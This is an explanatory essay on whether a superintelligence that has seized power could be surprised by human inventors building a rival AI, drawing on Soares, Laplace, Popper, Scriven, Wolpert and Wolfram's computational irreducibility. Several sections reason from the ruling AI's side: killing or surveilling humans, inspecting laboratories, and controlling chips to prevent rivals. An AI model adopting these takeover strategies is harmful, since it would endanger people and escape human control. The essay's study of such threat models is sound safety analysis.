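# Whether superintelligent systems could be blindsided by unforeseen human innovations

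## What it would mean for a superintelligence to be surprised by human inventors

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but writers on AI risk ask whether, after one or more such systems had taken power, any surviving humans still doing research could invent something the systems did not foresee. The most important such invention would be another superintelligence, since most others would leave the gap in ability between humans and the systems in power about as wide as before.

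The question matters because of an argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), in which the AI safety researcher Nate Soares gives two reasons why an AI wholly indifferent to humans would destroy them. The first is that the AI could use the energy in the sun and the biosphere. The second, which would hold even if energy were plentiful, is that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence can build another if left alone. Humans by themselves might stand no chance against the first system, but the next one they build could be a problem for it. Soares thinks it would probably be easier to take humans apart than to make all of the AI's infrastructure robust against whatever they come up with next. He adds in a footnote that it would also be easier than monitoring people who are trying to subvert the monitoring, though several replies to the post dispute how much effort that would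 take.

Much of this second answer depends on the first system not knowing what humans will do. If it knew in advance which laboratory would succeed, when, and with what design, it could leave everyone else alone and intervene at that laboratory the week before. On Soares's argument, humans are dangerous to the system largely to the extent that it cannot foresee or easily stop what they will do. A greater chance of surprise therefore gives it a stronger motive to remove the people who might surprise it.

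### Terms

A superintelligence in this sense, however far it exceeds humans, is still constrained by physics, the limits of measurement and limited computing power. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) considers a stronger system, one with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory, that is constrained only by physical law. This idealised system is useful for establishing limits, because no weaker system can do what it cannot. However, a real system has a finite number of chips and other uses for them, so it would not necessarily work out everything the idealised system could.

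An *incumbent* is a superintelligence, or a group of them, that already holds secure power when the human innovation appears. Secure power need not be total. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, allows for an AI that has taken over without achieving total dominance and still faces at least a slight threat from humans. A *newcomer* is a rival AI system that humans build after the incumbent has secured power.

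An innovation *blindsides* an incumbent when it harms the incumbent and the incumbent had not invented, predicted or detected it in time to respond. A human proof of an old conjecture would not count if it surprised the incumbent but did it no harm. An innovation that the incumbent noticed a month ahead would not count either, if a month was long enough to stop it.

"Human innovation" here means work that humans direct and that the incumbent does not control. It includes work done with AI tools, since human research already relies on them. A group that runs its literature searches through an assistant operated by the incumbent largely reveals to the incumbent what it is working on. Using older models on its own machines would avoid that disclosure, and may still make the group considerably more capable than its members would be alone. Some cases are less clear, such as the use of a program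 that the incumbent wrote and released years ago and that may or may not report back.

Finally, one can predict a discovery *in outline* or *in detail*. A prediction in outline gives the kind of discovery, the rough date and the likely source. For example, anyone who follows the battery industry can say that batteries will probably store more energy per kilogram in ten years than they do today, and can name some of the firms and laboratories likely to bring this about. A prediction in detail would specify which electrode material and electrolyte will make the improvement possible, and someone who knew that much could file the patent now.

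The general outlines of future inventions may be fairly easy to foresee. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about humans forecasting what machines will invent (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities). The same laws of physics constrain humans and superintelligences, so a superintelligence's inventions may look familiar. The reasoning seems at least as good for a superintelligence forecasting human inventions. An incumbent superintelligence would have a decent idea of what a better battery or chip could look like. How useful that is depends on its goal. It can use an outline to choose which factories to inspect, but it cannot design a countermeasure to a particular weapon from an outline alone.

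### Four conditions

For a human project to blindside an incumbent, all of the following must hold.

Condition 1: The incumbent has not already invented the thing.

Condition 2: The incumbent has not predicted it, either in detail or in an outline sharp enough to act on.

Condition 3: The incumbent has not detected the work while there was still time to respond.

Condition 4: The incumbent cannot absorb the result once it appears.

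The incumbent is safe from a given project if any one of these conditions fails. It might notice that a group of engineers' warehouse draws as much electricity as a town, even if it has no idea what they are attempting. If it misses the warehouse too, it might still survive because it owns nearly all the world's chips and factories, which leaves a newcomer of equal intelligence in a hopeless starting position. Soares's argument addresses only two of the four conditions. His remark about robust infrastructure concerns absorption, which he considers possible but resource-intensive, and his footnote on monitoring concerns detection. He does not ask whether the incumbent could have invented or predicted the newcomer's design beforehand, which would reduce the resources needed for both.

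Humans have an advantage of their own, which is that they need only one project to get through. A little arithmetic shows how the two advantages trade off. Let *q* be the chance that a given project meets every condition. It is a product of four factors, each of which takes the earlier ones as given:

*q* = P(not invented) × P(not predicted, given not invented) × P(not detected, given neither) × P(not absorbed, given none of these)

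If humans run *n* such projects, and the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that each factor is one in ten, so *q* is one in ten thousand. The chance of at least one success is then about 0.1 per cent with ten projects and about 63 per cent with ten thousand.

These numbers are invented, and the formula overstates the humans' chances in at least two ways. The count *n* should include only projects that could yield something harmful to a superintelligence, and there may never be ten thousand serious attempts to build a rival one (although *n* keeps growing as long as the incumbent rules and people keep trying). The projects are also unlikely to be independent. They would use similar methods and suppliers, and the same incumbent would watch them all, so several might get through a single blind spot in its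 surveillance, or it might stop them all if it has no blind spot.

If an idea is far from anything the incumbent has considered, the incumbent has neither invented nor predicted it, and may also find it harder to detect because it does not know which signs to look for. This favours the humans, since the later factors could be much larger than one would guess by considering each obstacle separately.

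### The case for near-perfect foresight

One position holds that a vastly smarter system could anticipate any research programme that humans might run. Its classic source is the French mathematician Laplace's *Essay on probabilities*, which he developed from a lecture of 1795. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of every being at one instant, and could analyse all of it. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". His model was astronomy. Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet and predicted its return for late 1758 or early 1759. Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun around the beginning of April 1759. Laplace thought the path of a single molecule of air was just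 as regular. He included human choices, since he held that even the freest will cannot act without a determining motive. On this view, a chemist's next idea is already determined, and only ignorance prevents an observer from predicting it.

Laplace himself did not think anyone could do this. He introduced the intelligence as a contrast to humans, who remain "infinitely removed" from it and so must rely on probabilities. A superintelligence would be much closer to it than we are, but would still lack the complete data and unlimited power of analysis that the argument requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* separates two claims that Laplace's passage combines: that the present fixes the future, and that someone can predict the future. It finds no logical connection between them for finite agents inside the world.

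In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) derives impossibility results for physical devices that observe, predict or recollect. The results hold whatever the laws of physics are. Even in a classical universe without chaos (the exponential growth of small errors), no such device could predict the future unerringly. Wolpert says that this proves Laplace wrong "in a limited sense". The results exclude only a predictor that never errs, and an incumbent would just need to be right about a few dozen laboratories.

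A more modern version of the position does not require complete data. In *That Alien Message*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) describes a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140 that sees stars brighten and dim at one bit per second. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. The civilisation spends ten years studying this first frame and arrives at two leading theories, one of which treats the pattern as a flat projection of objects in five-dimensional space. A second frame supports the projection theory, a third provides information about acceleration, and by the fifth the physicists see almost exactly what they expect. Much later they realise that the frames come from slow and rather dim aliens who run the humans' universe as a simulation. The humans work out the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the aliens' computer network and trick someone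 into mixing the chemicals for a first generation of nanomachines, all without the aliens suspecting anything. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, who are therefore roughly sixty billion times faster.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He grants that there are theoretical limits, for instance that one additional bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks these limits are far above anything his fictional physicists achieve. If an incumbent superintelligence took the physicists' place and human researchers took the aliens', it is hard to see how the researchers could keep a secret.

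However, the story can also be read as a warning to incumbents. The aliens are the incumbents and the simulated humans are the newcomers. The aliens own the computer on which the humans run and hold every material advantage, yet they lose to humans whose abilities they have misjudged. Staying cleverer and faster protects an incumbent in such a world, and it would lose that protection if a newcomer outstripped it. The story is fiction, and its outcome depends mostly on the speed ratio. It illustrates what a large cognitive advantage might be worth, but gives no evidence that such an advantage is attainable.

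### The case for limits

The other opening position is that no level of intelligence removes the need for computation, data and search. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the falling apple example. Two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, some ten billion times as much, so a webcam could not detect the attraction. It would record two apples of different mass falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks, if anything, like evidence against Newton's law of gravitation. To detect the force between objects in a laboratory, Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a torsion balance and a cage to keep out the wind. More frames would not help much, because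 frame 2001 adds almost nothing to the first two thousand.

Yudkowsky's defenders could fairly answer that he claimed less than this. He said that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps not as the leading hypothesis, and its equations are short enough for a very powerful reasoner to write down early. But this weaker claim doesn't help an incumbent much. An incumbent that lists a billion designs that might work, including a future newcomer's, has not usefully predicted the newcomer's design. It still has to find out which designs work, and that takes experiments, computation or a look inside the humans' laboratory. Titotal concedes that any real system would have more data than two images.

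Heninger and Johnson describe two ways a task can leave little headroom above human performance. It can be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. They place some predictions about the human brain in the hard group. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle*, written about present-day intelligence work, finds severe limits on prediction in complex environments for computers "of any level of power". It adds that prediction also suffers because AI systems often lack the data they need, even when they have plenty they don't need. The shortage is worst for targets that work at keeping secrets, such as North Korea. A clandestine laboratory would be another such target.

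Many people who expect superintelligence to be overwhelmingly powerful accept a good part of the case for limits on prediction. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter agreed that chaos rules out forecasting a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, but said this "would be a crazy thing to expect anyway". The same discussion includes the suggestion that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also accepts the limits but denies that they would stop such a system from outsmarting humanity. Perhaps the best reason for this view appears in a comment under *You can't predict a game of pinball*, which argues that the more an intelligence can control outcomes, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts.

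This is a serious reply, and it means an incumbent could rely mostly on detecting and absorbing human inventions rather than predicting them. If it controls every large data centre, it need not guess which design human researchers will try next, provided that no dangerous newcomer could run on anything smaller. But whether one could depends on what humans might yet invent, so the incumbent would still have to make some predictions.

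## Whether a discovery can be predicted before it is made

An incumbent superintelligence that could predict every human discovery in detail would have much less need to watch laboratories. Several philosophers have argued that such prediction is logically impossible, so more data or faster computers would not help. If they are right, and if their arguments apply to a superintelligence observing humans from outside, even the most capable incumbent could not rely on detailed prediction.

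### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The best-known of these arguments comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism*, which appeared as a book in 1957, was "historicism", his name for theories such as Marx's that claim to foretell the course of history from laws of social development. In the preface he condensed his case into five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out and discusses. In paraphrase they are:

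Step 1: The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.

Step 2: We cannot predict the future growth of our scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.

Step 3: Therefore, we cannot predict the future course of history.

Step 4: Therefore, there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.

Step 5: Therefore, the basic aim of historicism is misconceived, and historicism collapses.

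It is hard to deny that knowledge influences history, and McDonough gives the discovery of antibiotics as an example. He illustrates the inference to step 3 with Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from finite resources and population growth. Malthus did not know what people would later learn about producing food, managing land and controlling population. Popper thought his argument still allowed some social prediction. Economists, for instance, could predict that certain developments would follow under certain conditions.

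The argument therefore depends on step 2. Popper found this step convincing because, if knowledge grows, people cannot know today what they will first learn tomorrow. He admitted that this was not a proof. The example of Malthus is not a proof either, because it shows only that one man failed to foresee something. Popper said that he had a proof, which he published in *The Open Universe* in 1982. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the 1957 preface, quotes his description of it. The proof is meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict "its own future results" by scientific methods.

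This restriction to the predictor's own results matters because an outsider who already knows a result can predict its discovery without contradiction. In step 2, the people who make the prediction are the same people who will later make the discovery. But a mathematics teacher who gives a class some right-angled triangles to measure may predict that one of the pupils will discover Pythagoras's theorem by Friday, and can write the theorem down in advance because the teacher already knows it. An incumbent could predict human researchers' discoveries in the same way, provided that it already knew what they were about to find.

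Popper's argument still has some force for discoveries that would be new to both humans and the incumbent. Such a discovery is part of the incumbent's own future knowledge, so the incumbent is not an outsider with respect to it. A less direct problem is that the incumbent decides which chips humans may buy and which laboratories may stay open, and will presumably revise these decisions as it learns more. To predict human research twenty years ahead, it would have to predict its own decisions over that period, which depend partly on things it has yet to discover. It could remove most of this difficulty by adopting a fixed policy towards humans, but then it would be unable to adapt. The difficulty is probably small for predictions a few months ahead.

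McDonough traces step 2 to a different source, Popper's belief that history does not always follow fixed laws. Popper contrasted clocks, whose faults a repairer can find and correct, with clouds, which are irregular and keep changing shape. He thought the world resembled clouds more than modern scientists liked to admit. If he was right, an outside predictor would face much the same trouble as an inside one. But his view is a claim about the world and does not follow from the concept of a discovery, so one would have to support it with evidence about how quickly predictions of particular systems go wrong.

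### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who credits Popper, gives a simpler version of the argument in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). He imagines someone in the Stone Age predicting the invention of the wheel. A listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that the prediction can no longer come true, because describing the wheel has already invented it. Predicting a radically new concept requires explaining it, which only someone who already has the concept can do.

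This reasoning applies only to detailed predictions. Without inventing the wheel, the forecaster could have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, and that the discovery would probably come from people who dragged stones for a living. The reasoning is also weaker for some discoveries than for the wheel. A chemist can write down the formula of a molecule without knowing that the molecule cures a disease, and a mathematician can state exactly what a proof would establish without having the proof. In such cases, describing the discovery is easy, and most of the work is finding out whether the description is correct.

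MacIntyre shows that predicting an invention in detail amounts to already having the idea. His argument does not rule out that a system much cleverer than the Stone Age forecaster might have had the idea of the wheel for years. For an incumbent, failing to predict an invention in detail is therefore nearly the same as failing to invent it, and the remaining question is whether an incumbent could in fact have every important idea first.

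Having an idea is not quite the same as predicting when somebody else will have it. To know that the inhabitants of a particular valley will think of the wheel next spring, a system that has long known about wheels still needs a prediction about the inhabitants. However, a rough prediction may be good enough for its purposes, since it already knows what a wheel can do and what a half-finished one looks like.

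### People who try to be unpredictable

In the cases so far, the inventors take no interest in the forecaster, though they may have good reason to. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn about capitalism's weaknesses, and change their practices to prevent the revolution he predicted. The philosopher Scriven (1965) presents an extreme version of this idea in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*.

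One of his examples is an insurance agent who reviews a driver's terrible record and refuses to sell him collision cover. The agent has not announced any prediction, but the driver can tell that the agent expects another serious accident. He may then drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong. Scriven next considers a case in which the predictor gives nothing away at all. The person whose choice is at issue, whom we can call the avoider, satisfies three conditions:

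Condition 1: The avoider chooses rationally among two or more options, any of which is physically possible.

Condition 2: The avoider cares more about falsifying the prediction than about any difference between the options.

Condition 3: The avoider knows what information the predictor has, and can work out its consequences before the time comes to choose.

The avoider repeats the predictor's calculation and then does something else. If the predictor's information implied that the avoider would take option A, the avoider would work this out and take option B, so the prediction would be false. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none. Keeping the prediction secret does not help the predictor, because the avoider can work it out without being told.

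The predictor can't succeed by anticipating the trick and reversing the prediction, because the avoider would reproduce that reversal and any further ones. A better objection is that observers often know more about a person than the person does. Scriven answers that the avoider should employ observers of his own, since what one observer can learn another can. But he concedes that a predictor with data or skills unknown to the avoider can succeed for as long as they remain unknown. He advises such a predictor to save covert data until it would bring a very large gain, since using it sacrifices later success.

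Lewis and Richardson's 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, argues that Scriven's proof needs a premise he did not notice. The predictor must have enough computing capacity to finish the prediction, since otherwise its failure shows only that it was too slow. The avoider must have enough to finish duplicating that prediction. The amount each needs depends on how much computing the other does, because the predictor has to take account of the avoider's calculation, which is an attempt to duplicate the predictor's own. Scriven assumes that there is some pair of amounts at which both can finish. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and find no reason to accept it. They consider the fact that it leads to Scriven's conclusion a convincing reason to reject it.

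If the Compatibility Premise is false, the predictor and the avoider cannot both finish their calculations. When the predictor finishes, the avoider cannot learn the prediction and contradict it, so the predictor succeeds. When the predictor does not finish, it can only guess. Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given predictor there could be some avoider it cannot predict. Scriven wanted the stronger claim that there could be an avoider that no possible predictor could predict. He might try to establish it by letting the avoider calculate for as long as necessary, but then the predictor could do the same. Either both would eventually finish, which would make the Compatibility Premise true after all, or neither would ever stop, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

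All this favours a predictor that is far stronger than the people it predicts. A few hundred researchers with some older computers could not reproduce the forecasts of an incumbent that ran most of the world's data centres, and they would not know what information it had about them. Scriven's third condition therefore fails on both counts, and his proof depends on it. He similarly says that God can know what we will do only by keeping us from knowing what he knows, or by removing our ability to act against a prediction. An incumbent would have most of the required secrecy without any effort, because humans could not follow its reasoning.

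The incumbent could still reveal its predictions by acting on them, as the insurance agent did. If it sent inspectors to the three cities where it expected a forbidden project, researchers in a fourth city would learn, without any calculation, that it did not expect one there, which could be valuable to them. But the incumbent makes predictions in order to stay safe. If it predicts that a laboratory will succeed in March and then closes the laboratory in February, the prediction is false, but the incumbent has still achieved its aim.

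Scriven's argument is also of limited help to human inventors because his avoider picks from a list of available options. Researchers can choose where to work or which method to try first, but they cannot choose to have a particular insight. Even if the argument succeeded, it would mainly make the place, timing and direction of their work harder to predict. It would do little to hide the content of a discovery from a system that had already made it.

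### Wolpert on devices that predict each other

Lewis and Richardson discuss a race between two calculators. Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference*, which the previous section cited against Laplace, contains a theorem about two predictors that holds regardless of their speed. He describes a predicting device by its setup and its conclusion. The setup includes its program, its data and the question it is to answer, and the conclusion is always yes or no. A device can *infer* a quantity if, for every value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. This definition is very lenient, because the device need not understand the question and may be right by accident. Real prediction requires at least this much, so a real predictor cannot do anything the definition rules out.

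Wolpert's result against Laplace holds because one can always ask a device whether its answer to this very question will be "no". Either answer, "yes" or "no", would be wrong. More time would not help, and neither would including the correct answer in the device's program. The result resembles what Popper wanted to prove about self-prediction, although Wolpert dismisses parts of Popper's proof as formally meaningless. He adds that such limits are often irrelevant in practice, because people usually want a device to answer particular questions. For example, an incumbent that wants to know what a laboratory in Osaka will do next month is not asking about its own output.

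The theorem about two devices is that they cannot both infer each other's conclusions if they are independent. Two devices are independent if setting up one in a given way never prevents anyone from setting up the other in any way they like. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives an example with two people, Bob and Alice. We ask Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and at the same time we ask Alice whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". They cannot both be right, no matter how intelligent they are. If Bob thinks "yes" and is right, then Alice is also thinking "yes", so she wrongly believes that he is not. If Bob thinks "no" and is right, then Alice is also thinking "no", so she wrongly believes that he is thinking "yes".

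However, one of them can infer the other. In an example from the earlier paper, each cell of a grid contains a purple particle and a yellow particle, and each particle points up or down. The purple device chooses a row and reports which way the purple particle points, while the yellow device chooses a column and reports on the yellow particle. Suppose the two particles always point the same way in one row and always point in opposite ways in another. The purple device can then answer any question about the yellow device's report by choosing the appropriate row. To do the same, the yellow device would need one column in which the particles always agree and another in which they always disagree. Neither column can exist, because every column crosses both of those rows and so contains a cell where the particles agree and a cell where they disagree.

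Wolpert shows that in any set of independent devices at most one can infer all the others. The theorem allows the incumbent to be that one, with human researchers making up the rest. It would count against the incumbent only if humans could reliably infer the incumbent's conclusions, for example because they had stolen a copy of its forecasting program and the data it used. They would then be in nearly the same position as Scriven's avoider. The theorem may matter more if the incumbent is a group of independent superintelligences. At most one member could be guaranteed to foresee the conclusions of all the others, so most of them could not rule out that another member was about to help a human project.

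### Whether greater intelligence is enough

Even if none of these arguments rules out a greater mind foreseeing what a lesser one will do, it does not follow that a greater mind can always do so. An argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy may seem to support that conclusion, but it is about people predicting a more intelligent system. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that people cannot precisely and consistently predict such a system's specific actions, even if they know its goals. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence, which is impossible because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

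The proof assumes, much as MacIntyre does, that anyone who can foresee the content of a decision could also have produced it. It still allows that a person might foresee many of a superintelligence's decisions, though not all of them, and might foresee a result without the steps that lead to it. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of the chess program Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but could predict that it would try to win.

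If the proof is sound, a system must be at least as smart as someone to predict all of their decisions, but even being much smarter may not be enough. A superintelligence may lack relevant facts about the people it is trying to predict. There may also be no quicker way to find out what a process will produce than to run it, which Wolfram calls computational irreducibility.

A more capable agent may not always be able to predict a less capable one. Yampolskiy's own paper quotes a passage from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, according to which an AI that is less competent than humans overall might still be unpredictable to them. This could happen if it worked in a rich domain and explored a part of the search space (the set of all candidate ideas or designs) that humans have difficulty handling. The same could be true with the roles reversed. Human researchers might be worse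 than a superintelligent system at almost everything and still look somewhere that it rarely looked, perhaps because a mistaken theory had led them there. Most of what they found would probably be useless, but the system could fail to predict the occasional useful discovery.

An agent may be unable to predict a weaker agent's choices even in a domain where it is the better of the two. A chess master cannot predict which mistake a beginner will make on move twelve, but can be confident of winning. An incumbent superintelligence might be equally confident about humanity without knowing what any laboratory would try next. How far it should trust this confidence depends on how much harm a single unforeseen move could do. A beginner's lucky move rarely saves the game and never makes the beginner a stronger player than the master, but a lucky result in AI research might produce a newcomer more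 intelligent than the incumbent. Yampolskiy's argument would then apply in its original direction, because the incumbent would be the weaker party. It could perhaps guess the newcomer's goals, but not the steps the newcomer would take. The incumbent would therefore have a better chance of predicting the people building the newcomer than of predicting the newcomer once it was running.

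## Computational irreducibility and what it rules out

Even if it is logically possible for an incumbent superintelligence to predict human research, the prediction might take as much work as the research itself. The physicist Stephen Wolfram developed the best-known account of why this could happen. A formula can give a planet's position on an idealised orbit a million years from now as easily as its position tomorrow. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram argues that many systems allow no such formula. Predicting what such a system will do takes "almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself goes through. Wolfram calls these systems computationally irreducible.

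Predicting an irreducible system remains difficult even for someone who knows its rules and present state perfectly. Irreducibility therefore differs from chaos, in which small errors about the present state grow. Wolfram thinks it is closer to Gödel's theorem, which shows that some mathematical statements cannot be proved or disproved from a given set of axioms.

### Cellular automata

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, which are among the simplest systems that can behave in complicated ways. The kind he studied most consists of a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 "elementary" rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255 in such a way that the number, written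 in binary, spells out the rule. For example, 110 is 01101110 in binary. With 1 for black and 0 for white, rule 110 is therefore:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the row starts with a single black cell. The white cell on its left has the neighbourhood 001, so it turns black. The black cell has the neighbourhood 010 and stays black, while the white cell on its right has 100 and stays white. The next few rows, leaving out the white cells on either side, are:

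```
start           1
step 1         11
step 2        111
step 3       1101
step 4      11111
step 5     110001
step 6    1110011
step 7   11010111
```

In rule 110, the left edge of the pattern moves out by one cell per step, so its position is easy to predict any number of steps ahead. The pattern behind the edge is much harder to predict. For an arbitrary starting row, nobody has found a general way to compute the millionth row without doing most of the work of computing the rows before it.

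Rule 128 does have a shortcut. Under this rule, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black in the previous step. A block of 1,001 black cells in a white row therefore loses one cell at each end per step. After 300 steps, 401 black cells are left, and one can calculate this without computing the rows in between.

Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by their long-run behaviour. Class 1 rules, such as rule 128, settle into a uniform state. Class 2 rules produce periodic or nested patterns, and class 3 rules produce patterns that look random. Class 4 rules, such as rule 110, produce localised structures that move across a regular background and interact in complicated ways. Wolfram hypothesised from numerical experiments that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible.

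A pattern can look random and still have a shortcut. Rule 90, a standard example of class 3, makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black at the previous step. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black. The same method works for any number of steps that is a power of two. A process may therefore seem irreducible only because nobody has found a shortcut, and a superintelligence would probably find some that humans have missed.

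### What irreducibility guarantees

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, examines what irreducibility would prevent. He challenges a theory in the philosophy of science that calls a phenomenon "emergent" if irreducibility makes it impossible to predict except by simulation. He objects that Wolfram never makes clear what counts as a step and gives no formal proof, so he works through several more precise definitions.

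The definition that Tabatabaei Ghomi considers closest to Wolfram's own writing uses the halting problem. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any computer can, and Turing proved that no single algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether such a computer will ever halt. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, given the right starting row. Wolfram conjectures that the same is true of every process, natural or artificial, that does not settle into a constant or repeating pattern, which would presumably include a researcher's brain. Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks this conjecture is open to objection but accepts it for the sake of argument. Even then, Turing's proof rules out only a single algorithm that is right about every case, so there could still be a collection of algorithms that are each right about a broad range of cases.

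The halting problem also concerns questions without a deadline. It may be impossible to determine whether a program ever halts, but anyone can determine whether it halts within a million steps by running it that long. An incumbent's questions about laboratories would nearly all have deadlines. The same distinction applies to *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025), which claims to prove that questions about the future behaviour of any truly autonomous system are undecidable. If this is right, no method can answer every question about what a chemist will ever do, but an observer might still predict which compounds she will order by June.

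Other definitions rely on time complexity, which measures how quickly the number of operations grows with the size of a problem. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is a population of bacteria that starts with one bacterium. Every bacterium splits in two in each generation, and none die. He gives three ways to calculate the population after *n* generations:

Algorithm A goes through the generations in order, adding one bacterium for every bacterium already present. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 additions.

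Algorithm B: Go through the generations in order, doubling the total each time. This takes *n* doublings.

Algorithm C: Calculate 2ⁿ directly. With repeated squaring, the number of operations grows only as the logarithm of *n*.

For 32 generations, algorithm A needs 4,294,967,295 additions and algorithm B needs 32 doublings. Algorithm C needs five squarings, which, starting from 2, give 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and 4,294,967,296. B can produce the result long before A finishes, so B is a shortcut for A. C is likewise a shortcut for B, and it also skips most of the generations in between.

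The mathematician Rudy Rucker seems to take irreducibility to mean that no formula like the one in algorithm C exists. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that even without C, people could use B to predict the result of A. So the lack of a formula doesn't by itself make a process unpredictable.

Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye use a stricter definition, under which a process is irreducible if no alternative has a lower time complexity and every alternative must pass through approximations of all the intermediate steps. Tabatabaei Ghomi challenges this definition with an algorithm, B′, that performs more operations than B but has the same time complexity, because its operation count grows at the same rate. B finishes sooner and can therefore predict the result of B′. Even the inefficient algorithm A needs fewer operations than B′ until about the tenth generation. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition thus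 guarantees unpredictability only as the number of steps approaches infinity.

Some writers instead equate irreducibility with being NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method solves the problem exactly in a reasonable time once it becomes large. One example is finding the shortest round trip through a number of towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries for 100 towns. This estimate makes sense only if the demon checks the routes one by one, since good software can solve many problems of this size exactly. He replies that approximate solutions are often fast and accurate enough. People use them to plan wedding seating, and one group of researchers found that an amoeba could produce them. An incumbent would also rarely need an exact answer.

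Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility rules out prediction only if prediction must cover all cases, extend over infinite time, or be perfectly precise and certain. No science meets such standards. He uses the Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, to show that prediction is a matter of degree. For forecasts with two possible outcomes, the score runs from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 2 for one who is always certain and always wrong. A forecaster who is right 60 per cent of the time and claims 60 per cent confidence scores 0.48. One who is right equally often but claims 90 per cent confidence scores 0.66, which is worse than the 0.5 that anyone could get by answering fifty-fifty every time. An incumbent with mediocre forecasts of human research could still benefit from them, provided it knew they were mediocre.

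His argument shows that irreducibility does not by itself prevent useful prediction, but not that people can usefully predict any particular irreducible process. Beckage et al. (2012) similarly suggest that some irreducible processes may be more predictable than others. Finding out how much prediction remains possible requires studying particular systems.

### Ignoring the details

In 2004, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld reported in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that they could coarse-grain 240 of Wolfram's 256 rules, including members of all four classes. Coarse-graining means describing a system by large-scale variables and ignoring its fine detail, as when we give the temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules.

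They group the cells into blocks, replace each block with a single coarse cell, and look for a new rule that governs the coarse cells. For blocks of three cells, running the original rule for three steps and then converting the result to coarse cells must give exactly the same row as converting first and running the new rule for one step. This must hold for every possible starting row.

Rule 146, for example, belongs to class 3 and looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three cells and replaced each block with one coarse cell, which was black only if all three cells were black. The coarse cells follow rule 128, so one can predict exactly how the large black regions will shrink. The coarse pattern omits any detail narrower than three cells. A tiny change to the starting row can spread through the detailed pattern without limit, but the coarse pattern stays the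 same if the change does not affect the colour of any coarse cell.

Their longer 2006 paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, adds a more familiar example, Rule 184, which is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road. Each black cell is a car that moves right whenever the space ahead is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs gives a coarse rule that distinguishes empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams. The coarse rule predicts where the jams will be but does not track every car.

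The 16 rules they could not coarse-grain are 30, 45, 106, 154 and their versions with left and right or black and white swapped. They suspected they had failed only because they ran out of computing power. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) later extended part of the search from blocks of four cells to seven and found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules. The original search had therefore missed some coarse-grainings, but this does not establish whether limited computing power explains all 16 failures.

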